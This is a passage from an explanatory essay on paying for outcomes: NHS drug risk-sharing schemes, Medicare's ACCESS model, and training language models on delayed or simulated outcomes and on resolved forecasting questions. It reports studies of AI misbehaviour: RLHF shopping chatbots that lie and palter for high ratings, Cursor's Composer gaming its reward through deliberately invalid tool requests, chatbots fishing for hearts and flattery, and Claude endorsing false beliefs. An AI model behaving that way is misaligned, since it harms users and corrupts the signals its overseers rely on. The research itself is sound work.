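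Others had a stake too. The Department of Health and the four companies each paid a fifth of the central costs of collecting and analysing the data. All four companies had supported the two lead neurologists to attend conferences, and another author was a Department official who helped negotiate the scheme. These ties don't prove that the analysis was distorted, since a group independent of the sponsors interpreted the results and the main result went against the companies. But when the data were ambiguous, agreeing to wait let the companies keep their prices and patients keep their drugs, and only the payers lost out.

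### A better result with more time and other patients

In 2015, after six years of follow-up, and again in 2019, after ten, Palace and co-authors reported that disability had worsened more slowly than expected without treatment. A payer who had acted on the main two-year result might therefore have cut the price of drugs that were worth buying.

The published verdicts don't show how much of the reversal came from waiting longer, because the comparison group changed too. Palace and co-authors replaced the Ontario patients with an untreated group from British Columbia, whose records suited the comparison better. The longer period may also have contributed, since temporary ups and downs matter less over time and lasting disability matters more, as Boggild and colleagues had predicted. But the two-year results had already changed sign without any extra time.

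Following patients for longer can't correct for a bad comparison group. Suppose untreated patients in the old records lost 0.10 of a unit of quality of life, but similar patients today would lose only 0.08, perhaps because doctors now diagnose milder cases. A drug with no effect would then appear to prevent a fifth of the loss, no matter how many patients the scheme followed. Longer follow-up can make the error worse, because other aspects of care have more time to change.

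Randomly assigning some patients to go without the drugs would have dealt with this problem. Straight Statistics favours such trials, which compare cost-effectiveness in ordinary practice. The ethical argument for them is that doctors may know that a drug works but not whether it is worth its price. Withholding the drugs would have been hard to explain to patients who had just won access to them, and harder to maintain for ten years.

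### A refund after twelve weeks

The NHS made a much simpler deal for bortezomib (Velcade), a drug for the bone marrow cancer multiple myeloma. Myeloma cells usually produce an abnormal protein, M-protein, that doctors can measure in the blood. NICE's *Summary of VELCADE® Response Scheme* describes the company's proposal to replace the drug or credit the hospital if a patient's M-protein had not fallen by at least 25% within four cycles of treatment.

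Each three-week cycle used four vials at £762.38 each, so the NHS would know after about twelve weeks whether it was due a refund of up to £12,198. The final terms, which NICE (2007) announced, were stricter for the company. The NHS would keep paying for patients with a full or partial response, while those with only a minimal response would stop treatment and the company would refund the cost.

This contract didn't need a historical comparison group because relapsed myeloma rarely improves without treatment, so a large fall in M-protein soon after treatment is good evidence that the drug caused it. In multiple sclerosis, by contrast, patients recover from attacks with or without treatment, and a drug that works may only slow their decline.

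Testing M-protein instead of survival gives a quick and clear result, but patients ultimately care about living longer. A response suggests that the drug is acting on the cancer, yet the patient may relapse soon afterwards, and the NHS still pays in full.

It also gave hospitals a reason to report failures, since each one brought money back. The buyer could therefore gain by making the product look worse, whereas in most of the other schemes the party being paid supplies the evidence in its own favor. The company proposed to run the scheme on trust but kept the right to audit anonymous patient data if refunds were unexpectedly high.

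### Why a discount is often simpler

The company's scheme required someone to identify the patients who qualified, check their results against the contract and claim the money. The company had forecast no added administrative cost because doctors already measured M-protein after every cycle, but this was optimistic. The multiple sclerosis scheme required far more work, including annual examinations of thousands of people at about 70 clinics, a central database and years of statistical analysis.

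The bortezomib figures show why a buyer might prefer a discount. An average course cost £13,722, and under its original proposal the company expected to refund at least 15% of what the NHS spent, or about £2,060 per patient. If tracking and claiming refunds cost £200 per patient (an invented figure), a flat discount of 13.5% would leave the NHS equally well off. The NHS would also get the money immediately and have no refund claims to dispute.

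However, a discount would protect the NHS less than refunds. If the drug failed twice as often as expected, refunds would roughly double, while the discount would stay the same. This protection is most valuable when a drug's effect is very uncertain, but a reliable test may also take longest in those cases. For a drug with a well-known response rate, both sides can estimate the average refund in advance and agree to take it off the price.

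Companies may also prefer a discount. Refunds and confidential discounts both let them keep a high official price, which other countries may use in their own negotiations, but a discount avoids the risk of an unexpectedly large bill. Most of the NHS's later agreements of this kind have been simple confidential discounts.

### Medicare's new contract for chronic care

In the United States, CMS is trying to make outcomes cheaper to track by using connected devices and automatic data transfer. Its ACCESS model is a voluntary ten-year experiment that began on 5 July 2026. Organisations that treat patients through apps, video calls and home monitoring receive a fixed yearly sum for each patient, but keep the full amount only if enough patients improve. CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets* gives the rates for the first year of care.

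| Type of condition | Maximum per patient | What has to improve or stay under control |
|---|---|---|
| Early heart, kidney and metabolic disease | $360 | Blood pressure and weight; cholesterol or blood sugar for some patients |
| Established heart, kidney and metabolic disease | $420 | The same measures, with different blood sugar targets |
| Chronic muscle and joint pain | $180 | Pain and physical function, from questionnaires |
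| Depression and anxiety | $180 | Symptoms, from questionnaires |

A patient with high blood pressure meets the blood pressure target if the upper number ends below 130 or falls by at least 15 points. Someone who starts at 160 meets it at 145. Judging patients against their own starting point gives organisations less reason to avoid the sickest, and it removes the need for a crude cut-off like the one in the British GPs' contract. But a patient must meet every required target, so one who lowers their blood pressure but misses the weight target counts as a failure.

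Medicare pays 80% of the $360, or $288, and the patient owes the rest unless the organisation waives it. Medicare pays $24 a month until it has paid $144, and withholds the other half of its share until after the year ends. An organisation receives the full amount if at least 50% of its patients succeed. If fewer succeed, its payment falls in proportion, but never by more than half. With 1,000 patients and a 40% success rate, it would receive $230,400 of a possible $288,000 from Medicare.

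Under this formula, each additional success is worth $576 to that organisation while its success rate is between 25% and 50%, and nothing above 50%. CMS plans to raise the threshold as organisations spend longer in the scheme, and will publish their results, adjusted for how ill their patients are. Medicare can also make a separate deduction if too many patients start duplicate treatment elsewhere, but it applies only the larger of the two deductions.

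CMS handles missing data more strictly than the multiple sclerosis scheme did. It counts patients who drop out or lose touch as failures, but excludes those who move out of the area. Organisations therefore have a strong reason to keep track of patients, and perhaps also to recruit those who seem likely to stay.

The horizon is nominally 12 months but can be shorter. CMS's *Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) Model Request for Applications* originally required final measurements at the end of the year, even if a patient had met the targets earlier, to make sure the improvement lasted. The later rules let organisations report success up to 90 days early for heart, kidney and metabolic conditions, and 180 days early for pain, depression and anxiety. The success still counts if the patient then gets worse. Blood pressure varies from day to day, so an organisation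 that measures often during those last months has more chances to record a good reading.

Some patients will improve without any help, especially if they sign up when their symptoms are at their worst. The payment formula doesn't correct for this, so organisations can earn money for patients who would have recovered anyway. In the first year, CMS randomly assigns about one in ten eligible applicants to a control group that can't join for 12 months and keeps its usual Medicare care. An independent evaluator can then compare the groups' health and costs, which was impossible in the multiple sclerosis scheme. This comparison should account for natural improvement and show whether ACCESS as a whole works, but it won't change what organisations earn.

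The small payments leave little money for administration, yet organisations must submit measurements at the start, roughly every three months and at the end, and keep records for audits. Barr (2026), in *VBC Risk Is Outpacing Provider Readiness, CMS Must Act*, argues that many clinicians and health systems lack the measurement systems that such contracts require. CMS also has to watch for overtreatment, since an organisation could reach a blood pressure target by prescribing more drugs than is safe.

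CMS accepted 160 organisations for the launch (Payerchin, 2026, *New Medicare ACCESS model aims to reward results, not volume*). In late November, it was still writing to patients to explain the scheme (NCPA, 2026, *CMS is spreading the word on ACCESS*). The first patients don't complete their 12 months until July 2027, and organisations have another 60 days to report the results. Before then, CMS will add heart failure, COPD, substance use disorders and help with quitting tobacco in the spring, and lengthen the payment period for muscle and joint pain (Vaidya, 2026, *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027*).

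## Rewarding an AI adviser after simulated outcomes

The multiple sclerosis scheme took seven years to produce its first analysis. Liang and colleagues propose hindsight simulation, which avoids such a wait because a model predicts the outcome. They call the full training method Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS).

### From conversation to rating

In the main experiment, a shopping chatbot has three products to offer and can see the price and eight features of each. The customer can't see the features and sometimes can't see the prices. Each customer has one essential requirement, such as 8K resolution. The customer questions the chatbot, then buys one of the products or nothing. A second model, called the world model, then simulates the result. For example, the new television might not play 8K films.

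The customer does the same with another shop's chatbot, learns both results, and then says which shop gave better service. In the ordinary RLHF used for comparison, the customer states a preference before learning the results.

Liang and colleagues used only simulated customers to train two Llama language models from Meta as the chatbot. A much larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, acted as both the customer and the world model. The researchers collected 11,000 comparisons for each of three tasks: shopping, recommending restaurants and advising on online courses.

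The paper also tests two levels of hindsight. With partial hindsight, customers learn limited information, such as whether the product they bought meets their requirement. With full hindsight, which the paper calls "oracle" hindsight, they learn everything, including what they could have bought instead.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues use the term foresight value for what the customer expects the purchase to be worth straight after the conversation. In simplified form,

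foresight value = sum over *s* of *b*(*s*) × *U*(*s*),

where *s* is a possible state of the world, *U*(*s*) is what the purchase is worth to the customer in that state, and *b*(*s*) is the probability the customer gives to that state after the conversation. The hindsight value replaces the customer's probabilities with the world model's, *w*(*s*):

hindsight value = sum over *s* of *w*(*s*) × *U*(*s*).

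Suppose a television is worth 1 to the customer if it has 8K resolution and −1 if it doesn't. The customer first thinks there is a 30% chance that it does, so the foresight value is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. The chatbot then says the television is 8K, and the customer's estimate rises to 95%. The foresight value is now 0.9, although the television hasn't changed. A world model that uses the product's specification might put the chance at 5%, which gives a hindsight value of −0.9 whatever the chatbot said.

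### Why an inaccurate simulation can still help

Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation can be inaccurate as long as its errors don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer. The chatbot then gains nothing by trying to distort the prediction. If the simulator is a language model, developers can meet this condition by leaving the conversation out of its prompt.

The table uses invented figures to test the argument. The television lacks 8K resolution. If the chatbot lies about this, the customer buys the television, and the purchase scores 1 or −1 depending on the simulated result. If the chatbot is honest, the customer buys nothing and the score is 0.

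| World model | Average score for lying | Score for honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | −1.0 | 0 |
| Wrong 20% of the time, whatever the chatbot says | −0.6 | 0 |
| Wrong 40% of the time, whatever the chatbot says | −0.2 | 0 |
| Reads the conversation and accepts 70% of lies | +0.4 | 0 |

Random errors in the simulator weaken the incentive to be honest, but they don't reverse it unless the simulator is wrong more than half the time. If the simulator reads the conversation and its predictions are easily skewed by what it reads, the adviser is rewarded for lying, as it was when the reward depended on the customer's own foresight.

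Keeping the conversation from the world model removes the chatbot's incentive to mislead it, but this is not enough on its own, because the chatbot can still benefit from the world model's fixed mistakes. Suppose the world model always predicts that one brand's televisions have 8K, when half of them don't. The error doesn't depend on the conversation, but the chatbot still influences which television the customer buys, so training would reward it for steering people towards that brand.

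The customer also remembers the conversation when giving the final rating, so a chatbot may get some credit for charm even after a disappointing result.

The condition is harder to meet outside shopping tasks. A shopper has four options, and the simulator needs to know only which one they chose. If someone asks for help with a letter to an estranged brother, the assistant's text is the action, so the simulator has to read it. A developer could show the simulator the letter and hide the assistant's assurances that it will be well received, but a persuasive letter might still mislead the simulator.

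*Beyond Reactive Safety* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulates consequences for society in this more open-ended setting. A language model reads a response, predicts chains of events that might follow over days, months or years, and describes how they would affect groups such as small business owners. The original model uses these predictions to rewrite its response, and developers can then train it to prefer the rewritten version. On existing safety tests, the method won more than 70% of comparisons on average against strong alternatives. Those tests measure only the responses' safety, so they don't show whether the predicted events would have happened. The simulator also starts from the response, so the method lacks the independence that Liang and colleagues' argument requires.

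### Higher ratings and worse purchases

Liang and colleagues measure the true utility of each simulated purchase. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that fails the customer's requirement scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

In one conversation, a customer wanted the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Options A and C had 8K and cost $1,860 and $1,438 respectively. Option B cost $1,010, but its resolution was not specified. If B lacks 8K, C scores 1,438/1,438 = 1, A scores 1,438/1,860 = 0.77 and B scores −1. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings said that B had 8K, and the customer bought it. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight recommended C.

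The table gives Llama-2-7B's average results in the shop. Ratings run from −1 (very dissatisfied) to 1 (very satisfied). PPO and DPO are common training methods. PPO generates and scores new responses throughout training, while DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons.

| Training | Average rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
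| PPO, partial hindsight, weaker world model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

A chatbot trained with ordinary RLHF got almost perfect ratings, but its customers would have been much better off buying nothing. Training with PPO harmed customers more than training with DPO, perhaps because PPO let the chatbot keep finding new ways to please them.

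Hindsight made true utility positive, at 0.18, but that is not much better than the 0 a chatbot would score by sending every customer away. Ratings were also much lower than under RLHF, which might deter a company that competes on customer satisfaction.

The third row uses the chatbot's own model as the weaker world model, which simulates outcomes less accurately than the 70B model. True utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, which supports the claim that a rough simulation can be good enough. But Liang and colleagues did not try a simulator that reads the conversation, so they did not test how much the independence condition matters.

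The restaurant and course tasks, which used Llama-3-8B, showed the same pattern. Even after training only on shopping, the hindsight model did better than the original Llama-3-8B on tests of truthfulness and privacy, while the RLHF model generally did worse. For example, the original model refused 62% of requests for private email addresses, the RLHF model 58% and the hindsight model 71%.

Four of the five researchers and two colleagues later examined the RLHF models more closely in *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). They measured how often the chatbot claimed that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted. When the product lacked the feature, false claims rose from 11.8% before RLHF to 67.9% afterwards. When the chatbot had no information about the feature, unfounded claims rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

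The researchers also estimated what the model "believed" from the probabilities it gave to different answers. RLHF seemed to change what the model told customers much more than what it could work out about the product. After training, the most harmful behavior was "paltering", or misleading people with literally true statements. Checking only for false statements would miss this, but a customer who received the wrong product might notice. The study adds detail about the harm from immediate ratings, but it used the same RLHF models and did not test hindsight training again, so it is not an independent replication of that remedy.

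### A study with 200 people

Liang and colleagues then tested two trained versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people recruited online. Each person received a shopping requirement and was randomly assigned to one of the chatbots. After deciding what to buy, they rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

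| Measure | RLHF | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

The first row alone gives a developer no reason to prefer the hindsight model, but the other three show a large difference in its favour. This experiment is a stronger test than the simulations because real people made the decisions, and the second rating depended on the product's actual features, not on another simulation.

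The sample is smaller than it looks, however, because there were only ten shopping scenarios and the researchers had generated the chatbots' answers in advance. Ten people tested each chatbot in each scenario. The results are therefore strong evidence of how shoppers react to those answers, but weaker evidence of how the chatbots would behave elsewhere. The hindsight model did consistently better across the ten scenarios, so one unusual conversation can't explain the result.

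Participants also had little at stake, since they received $1.10 for about five minutes' work and spent none of their own money. Those who bought learned the outcome almost immediately, but those who left without buying received no further information, so a chatbot that talked a customer out of a good purchase would not have received a lower rating for it.

Another study checked whether the simulated customers behaved like real ones. Thirty people compared two shops in each of ten scenarios, and the AI customer agreed with the majority every time. It made the same purchasing decisions as people 95% of the time. The agreement across all ten scenarios is encouraging, but a simulator that agreed with the majority only three-quarters of the time would still match it in all ten in about 6% of such tests.

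*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) found that the choice of simulated user can affect how an assistant performs with real people. It compared two assistants, one trained with a model told to play a user and the other with a simulator that had learned from real users' messages. In tests with people, the second assistant won 57.3% of comparisons. The simulated shoppers were also role-playing, though their task was much narrower than ordinary conversation.

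### Outcomes the customer doesn't notice

Liang and colleagues give an example in which partial hindsight failed. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both had them, but A cost $950 and B cost $770. The hindsight-trained chatbot said that only A met the requirement, and the customer bought it, overpaying by $180 for a true utility of 770/950 = 0.81. The racks did adjust, and nothing in the outcome would have revealed that the cheaper model had them too. Full hindsight would have revealed this, but customers rarely get that much information in practice.

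In more serious cases, people may never realise that advice has harmed them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for signs of this in conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude (*Who's in Charge?*, 2026). In about 50 cases, users had adopted conspiracy theories or other false beliefs that Claude endorsed, and seemed to have acted on them, for example by ending relationships. Most still held the beliefs and expressed no regret. In a similar number of cases, users had sent personal messages that Claude drafted or coached them on, and many regretted it immediately.

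Ratings followed the same pattern. Conversations where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, while those where users had acted against their own values received a much lower share. Waiting would therefore help more with the messages than with the conspiracy theories. Such cases were very rare, and the researchers could see only what users said in one conversation, so some people may have changed their minds later.

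Longer simulations might expose more harm. Liang and colleagues prove that, as *N* grows, a rating based on the first *N* steps after the advice approaches the rating someone would give after seeing everything. If each step counts for *γ* times as much as the one before, the error in comparing two assistants is at most *γ*^(*N*+1) times the largest possible difference. With *γ* = 0.9, this maximum error is 31% of the largest possible difference after 10 steps, 11% after 20 and 0.5% after 50.

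But the proof assumes that the customer sees the true consequences, and errors in a simulation tend to build up over many steps. It also assumes that later consequences count for less, so a disaster at step 50 would have only 0.5% of the weight of one at the start. The experiments don't test any of this, because the customer learns everything relevant as soon as the product arrives. Liang and colleagues accept that more complex situations would need simulations that adapt as events unfold.

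Researchers can measure the real consequences of advice by following up with people later. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% later reported following its advice. Two to three weeks after the conversation, the researchers found no lasting benefit to well-being. They did not use these results to train a model. A trial like this can show whether advice helps on average, but not which piece of advice helped which person, and a training method needs something closer to the latter.

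### Training on what users do next

*Position* (2026), a paper arguing that developers should optimise language models for users' well-being, notes that companies rarely measure long-term outcomes and would struggle to turn them into frequent training signals. But they have plenty of data on what users do over the next few minutes or hours, and several teams have begun to train on it.

The shortest delay between a response and its reward is one message. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, show a model the user's next message and measure how this changes the probability of each word in its original response. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no answer, the model adds an explanation, and the user complains. If the first word of the explanation had a probability of 60% before the model saw the complaint and 20% after, that word's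 training signal is ln(0.2/0.6) = −1.1, and the model becomes less likely to add the explanation next time.

Training on 14,000 real conversations raised the score of one model, Qwen3-8B, from 49.3% to 51.9% on a test of general helpfulness and from 83.9% to 85.0% on a test of following instructions. The method is good at catching mistakes that users notice straight away, but a customer who had just been wrongly told that a television was 8K would probably reply with thanks.

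Programmers often discover mistakes a little later, when they run or revise the code. The company behind the coding tool Cursor trains its Composer model partly on whether users keep the model's edits and whether they send a dissatisfied reply. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that this feedback usually arrives within an hour. In a test with users, edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

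Composer also learned to game the reward. The developers had been discarding examples that contained an invalid tool request, such as a malformed command to read a file. The model learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of its score. British GPs could likewise raise their scores by excluding patients they had failed to treat successfully. The developers responded by counting invalid requests as failures, as Medicare's ACCESS scheme does with patients who drop out. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it hadn't written.

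Jackson and colleagues rely on real users partly because simulating them introduces errors. They expect feedback to become slower but more informative as the model takes on longer tasks. Slower feedback would suit their current system poorly, because it works best with feedback on the version being trained and can release a new version every five hours. At that pace, feedback that arrived a month later could be about a model 144 versions old.

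Another option is to find an early signal that predicts a later outcome. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), Meta looked for such a signal among users of its chatbot. Those who gave more heart reactions on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. Meta trained a model to predict which responses would attract hearts, then used the prediction as one of three rewards, alongside helpfulness and safety.

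The version that put the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them from real users, but its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. Models that put too much weight on this reward also began adding farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The link between hearts and return visits was observed among people using earlier models, and it may not hold for a model that has learned to solicit hearts. Return visits are also a doubtful measure of benefit, since people may return to a chatbot out of dependence. Han and colleagues did not train on return visits directly, and they caution that these long-term signals can be much harder to model.

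It can be hard to tell which response earned a delayed reaction. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes another set of chatbots, reports that users often gave no thumbs-up to a useful clarifying question but did give one to the answer that followed. A model trained to predict thumbs-up ratings therefore favoured long answers over questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when exchanging thanks and good wishes, so the model learned to favour flattery. After an unsuccessful experiment, the developers stopped using these predictions as a direct reward for reinforcement learning and used them only to help rank candidate responses.

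## Training language models to forecast resolved events

A company can train a language model to forecast without waiting for outcomes by using events that are already over. The model is given only information that was available before the outcome was known and outputs a probability. A proper scoring rule then computes a reward from that probability and the actual result. Training a chatbot on its users' later reactions, by contrast, requires waiting for those reactions.

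### One question and four forecasts

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) take news articles published up to a past date and use them to write a question about an event that resolves later. One question in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, also by Turtel and colleagues, asks whether the Trump administration would announce a suspension or end of its 50% tariffs on imports from India before 1 March 2026. The model being trained reads articles published by 15 January, reasons in writing and gives a probability. A second model, whose weights stay fixed, reads later articles and records whether the event happened, without seeing the forecasts.

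The model answers each question several times, and its answers differ because its output is partly random. Suppose it gives the four forecasts below (the numbers are invented). The Brier reward is the Brier score with a minus sign, so 0 is perfect and −1 is the worst possible. The training program then calculates each forecast's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward. That average is −0.40 if the event happens and −0.25 if it doesn't.

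| Forecast | Reward if it happens | Advantage | Reward if it doesn't | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.81 | −0.41 | −0.01 | +0.24 |
| 30% | −0.49 | −0.09 | −0.09 | +0.16 |
| 50% | −0.25 | +0.15 | −0.25 | 0.00 |
| 80% | −0.04 | +0.36 | −0.64 | −0.39 |

The program then updates the weights to make responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Comparing forecasts of the same event removes some of the effect of luck, because a surprising result lowers most of the rewards together and the advantages depend only on the differences between them.

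Luck can still affect which forecast training reinforces. Suppose the model made forecasts of 10%, 30%, 50% and 80%, the articles justified 30%, and the event happened anyway. Training would then reinforce the 80% forecast most. Over many such questions, the event would happen in 30% of cases, and the forecasts' average advantages would be +0.04, +0.08, +0.04 and −0.17, respectively. The right forecast comes out ahead only on average, so the method needs many questions.

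*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) illustrates the randomness of feedback from outcomes with a fair coin, where any forecast other than 50% has an even chance of beating the correct one. In the paper's experiments, which used arithmetic problems, this kind of randomness usually did harm. Training on real events has gone better than those experiments would suggest.

### Keeping the answer from the model

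The questions in the larger of Turtel and colleagues' two datasets took between 7 and 90 days to resolve, and all had resolved before training began. Developers can't make this period much longer. They use events from after the model's general training data ends, because otherwise the model may recall the result instead of forecasting it. For a model released in July 2025 and trained on events up to February 2026, that leaves about seven months. Training on 25-year forecasts like those Tetlock and colleagues scored would require a model whose general training data ended around 2001. Developers have therefore chosen horizons they can score, much as the organisers of the forecasting tournaments did.

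Asking a model to ignore what it knows doesn't work. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested several kinds of instruction and found that models kept an advantage on events from before their knowledge cutoff, even when their written reasoning seemed to follow the instructions.

The answer can also leak through the articles. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) checked Google's date filter on 393 resolved questions and DuckDuckGo's on 389. Later information often got through, because publishers update old pages, show links to newer stories beside them or give the wrong date. A frozen archive prevents only some of these leaks. *OracleProto* (2026) found a leak in a question about a race in Monaco. Articles were permitted up to the day before the recorded resolution date, and a report of the race was dated that day.

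The fact that a question has been resolved can reveal its answer. Suppose a developer in 2026 includes a resolved question about whether one company will buy another by 2030. The answer must be yes, because nobody can confirm a no until 2030. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) therefore recommends using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of scoring.

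Leaks inflate a model's test scores, and they may do more damage in training. If an agent's searches sometimes turn up the event's outcome, those searches earn the highest rewards, and the model learns to find leaks instead of forecasting.

Other events are hard to score because it isn't clear what happened. One of Turtel and colleagues' questions is whether Russia and Ukraine will sign a formal ceasefire, and its rules have to exclude informal "understandings" and one-sided pauses in the fighting. The researchers drop any question that the second model can't resolve confidently. That model's mistakes add noise, but they don't depend on the forecasts. Liang and colleagues wanted the same independence from their simulator.

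Dropping unclear cases leaves events with clearer outcomes than the ones people worry about. The remaining events also all come from a short period of recent history. A model trained on eighteen months of news can learn a good deal about tariffs and elections, but very little about disasters that come once in a century.

### A 27% better Brier score

For *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, an open 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on 5,120 questions. They sampled four forecasts per question and used the logarithmic score as the reward. The training forecasts were dated July 2024 to January 2025, and all the test forecasts were dated later.

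On 293 questions that people had written for the forecasting site Metaculus, the model's Brier score improved by 27%, from 0.247 to 0.179. On 500 questions generated in the same way as the training set, it improved by 19%, from 0.243 to 0.198. The trained model also beat an untrained Qwen model seven times its size, which scored 0.211 on the Metaculus questions. Asking the original model seven times and taking the median barely helped.

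Before training, however, the model scored hardly better than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%. Its calibration error, the average gap between the probabilities a model states and how often the events happen, also fell from 0.22 to 0.10 on the Metaculus questions. Much of the gain may therefore have come from dropping misplaced confidence rather than from getting better at telling which events would happen.

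### Five proper rules compared

Any proper scoring rule gives a forecaster the best expected score for an honest report, so the choice of rule might make no difference. Turtel and colleagues tested this in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* by training GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, under five different rules and keeping the rest of the set-up the same. They used 7,076 questions for training and 965 for testing. Each run used 200 batches of 32 questions, with eight forecasts per question, so the model didn't complete one pass through the training set.

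The spherical score divides the probability *p* given to the actual outcome by √(*p*² + (1 − *p*)²). The two beta scores come from a family of rules that lets the designer choose which errors to penalise most. Beta(2,8) penalises errors most around a probability of 12%, and Beta(8,8) around 50%. The last column gives the average response length in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Reward | Brier score | Calibration error | Response length |
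|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 663 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 2,692 |

All five rules improved the Brier score by more than chance would explain. In the test set, 28.5% of the events happened, so a forecaster who gave that probability every time would score 0.204. The original model did about 9% better than this, and the best of the trained models did about 19% better.

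Training improved the general level of the models' forecasts more than their ability to tell events that would happen from events that wouldn't. Given one event of each kind, the original model gave the event that happened a higher probability 72% of the time, and the Brier-trained model did so 75% of the time. Turtel and colleagues estimated that about 60% of the gain under both the Brier and the logarithmic reward came from removing bias, meaning probabilities that were too high or too low overall. The trained models gave low probabilities more often, so they probably learned in part that most events people ask about don't happen. That is useful to know, but it could mislead a model on a set of questions where most of the answers are yes.

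Scoring rules with the same ideal answer produced different forecasters because training moves the model in small steps by comparing imperfect forecasts. Training therefore depends on how much worse the other reports score than the best one, while properness only proves which report is best.

Suppose a model samples two forecasts, 1% and 5%, for an event that then happens. The 5% forecast scores 0.08 higher under the Brier reward and 1.61 higher under the logarithmic reward. If the forecasts are 45% and 55% instead, the gaps are 0.10 and 0.20. The gap is therefore similar in both cases under the Brier reward, but eight times as large in the first case under the logarithmic reward. With unlimited data and training, models trained on either reward should make the same forecasts, but after 200 steps they differ because they have learned different things first.

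Beta(8,8), the extreme case, gives errors in forecasts near 10% over a thousand times less weight than errors in forecasts near 50%. Most of the events didn't happen, so many good forecasts were low, and the rule gave almost no feedback on them. This may be why the model's calibration hardly improved. All five runs also used the same learning rate, which may have suited some rules better than others.

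These differences are uncertain because most of the rules had only one training run. The researchers repeated the Brier and logarithmic runs three times each. The models trained on the logarithmic score had a slightly better average Brier score (0.165) than the models trained on the Brier score itself (0.166). They were also better calibrated on average, with an error of 0.043 against 0.066, though the worst of them did worse than the best Brier-trained model. A more consistent difference was that the Brier-trained models made more use of relevant information, while the models trained on the logarithmic score had less bias and less random variation. All of these results come from one base model and one dataset.

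### When the training program undoes the rule

A model trained on a proper reward can still learn to report the wrong probability. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used version of the training method, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *ALPHABET* that this division can change which forecast the model learns to give.

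Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening and the model's two sampled forecasts are 8% and 12%. If the event happens, the 12% forecast scores better by 0.072. If it doesn't, the 8% forecast scores better by only 0.008, but that outcome is nine times as likely. The two effects cancel, since 10% of 0.072 equals 90% of 0.008, so the forecasts stay centred on 10%. Dividing the score difference by the spread of the two scores makes it the same size in both cases. The lower forecast still scores better nine times out of ten, so training now pushes the model towards 0%.

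Ye and colleagues trained models with and without the division. With it, both the Brier and logarithmic scores got steadily worse, while the model picked the right outcome about as often as before, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that models trained on outcomes can drift towards forecasts of 0% and 100%. The division, which Turtel and colleagues leave out, is one possible cause.

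### Agents that search and forecast again

Turtel and colleagues give their models the articles, so the models learn only how to read them. Ye and colleagues instead trained GLM-4.5-Air, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, as an agent that searches a dated news archive and reads what it finds. The agent forecasts the same event on several dates before it resolves, and each forecast gets its own score, so 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket provided 3,965 training tasks.

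Many of the questions had more than two possible answers, so Ye and colleagues used a Brier score that adds up the errors for all of them and runs from 0 to 2. Training on several dates per event lowered the score from 0.731 to 0.626 on their main test, while training on only one date per event lowered it to 0.668. The benefit of using several dates was 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks before the result, but only 0.017 for those made in the last three days. Some of this benefit may come from the larger number of training tasks, although both versions had the same number of updates.

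To find out what the agent had learned, the researchers gave several models the articles that the original and trained agents had collected. The trained agent's articles improved these models' scores by 0.011 to 0.016. When the original and trained models read the same articles, the trained one scored about 0.06 better. Most of the gain therefore came from getting better at turning evidence into probabilities. The trained agent still did worse than the crowd, giving the eventual outcome about a third less probability on average.

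One version also kept a notebook from one date to the next, and it did slightly worse. Ye and colleagues suggest that this was because they rewarded each date separately, so the agent got no reward for writing a note that improved a later forecast.

### Confidence in an answer that is already known

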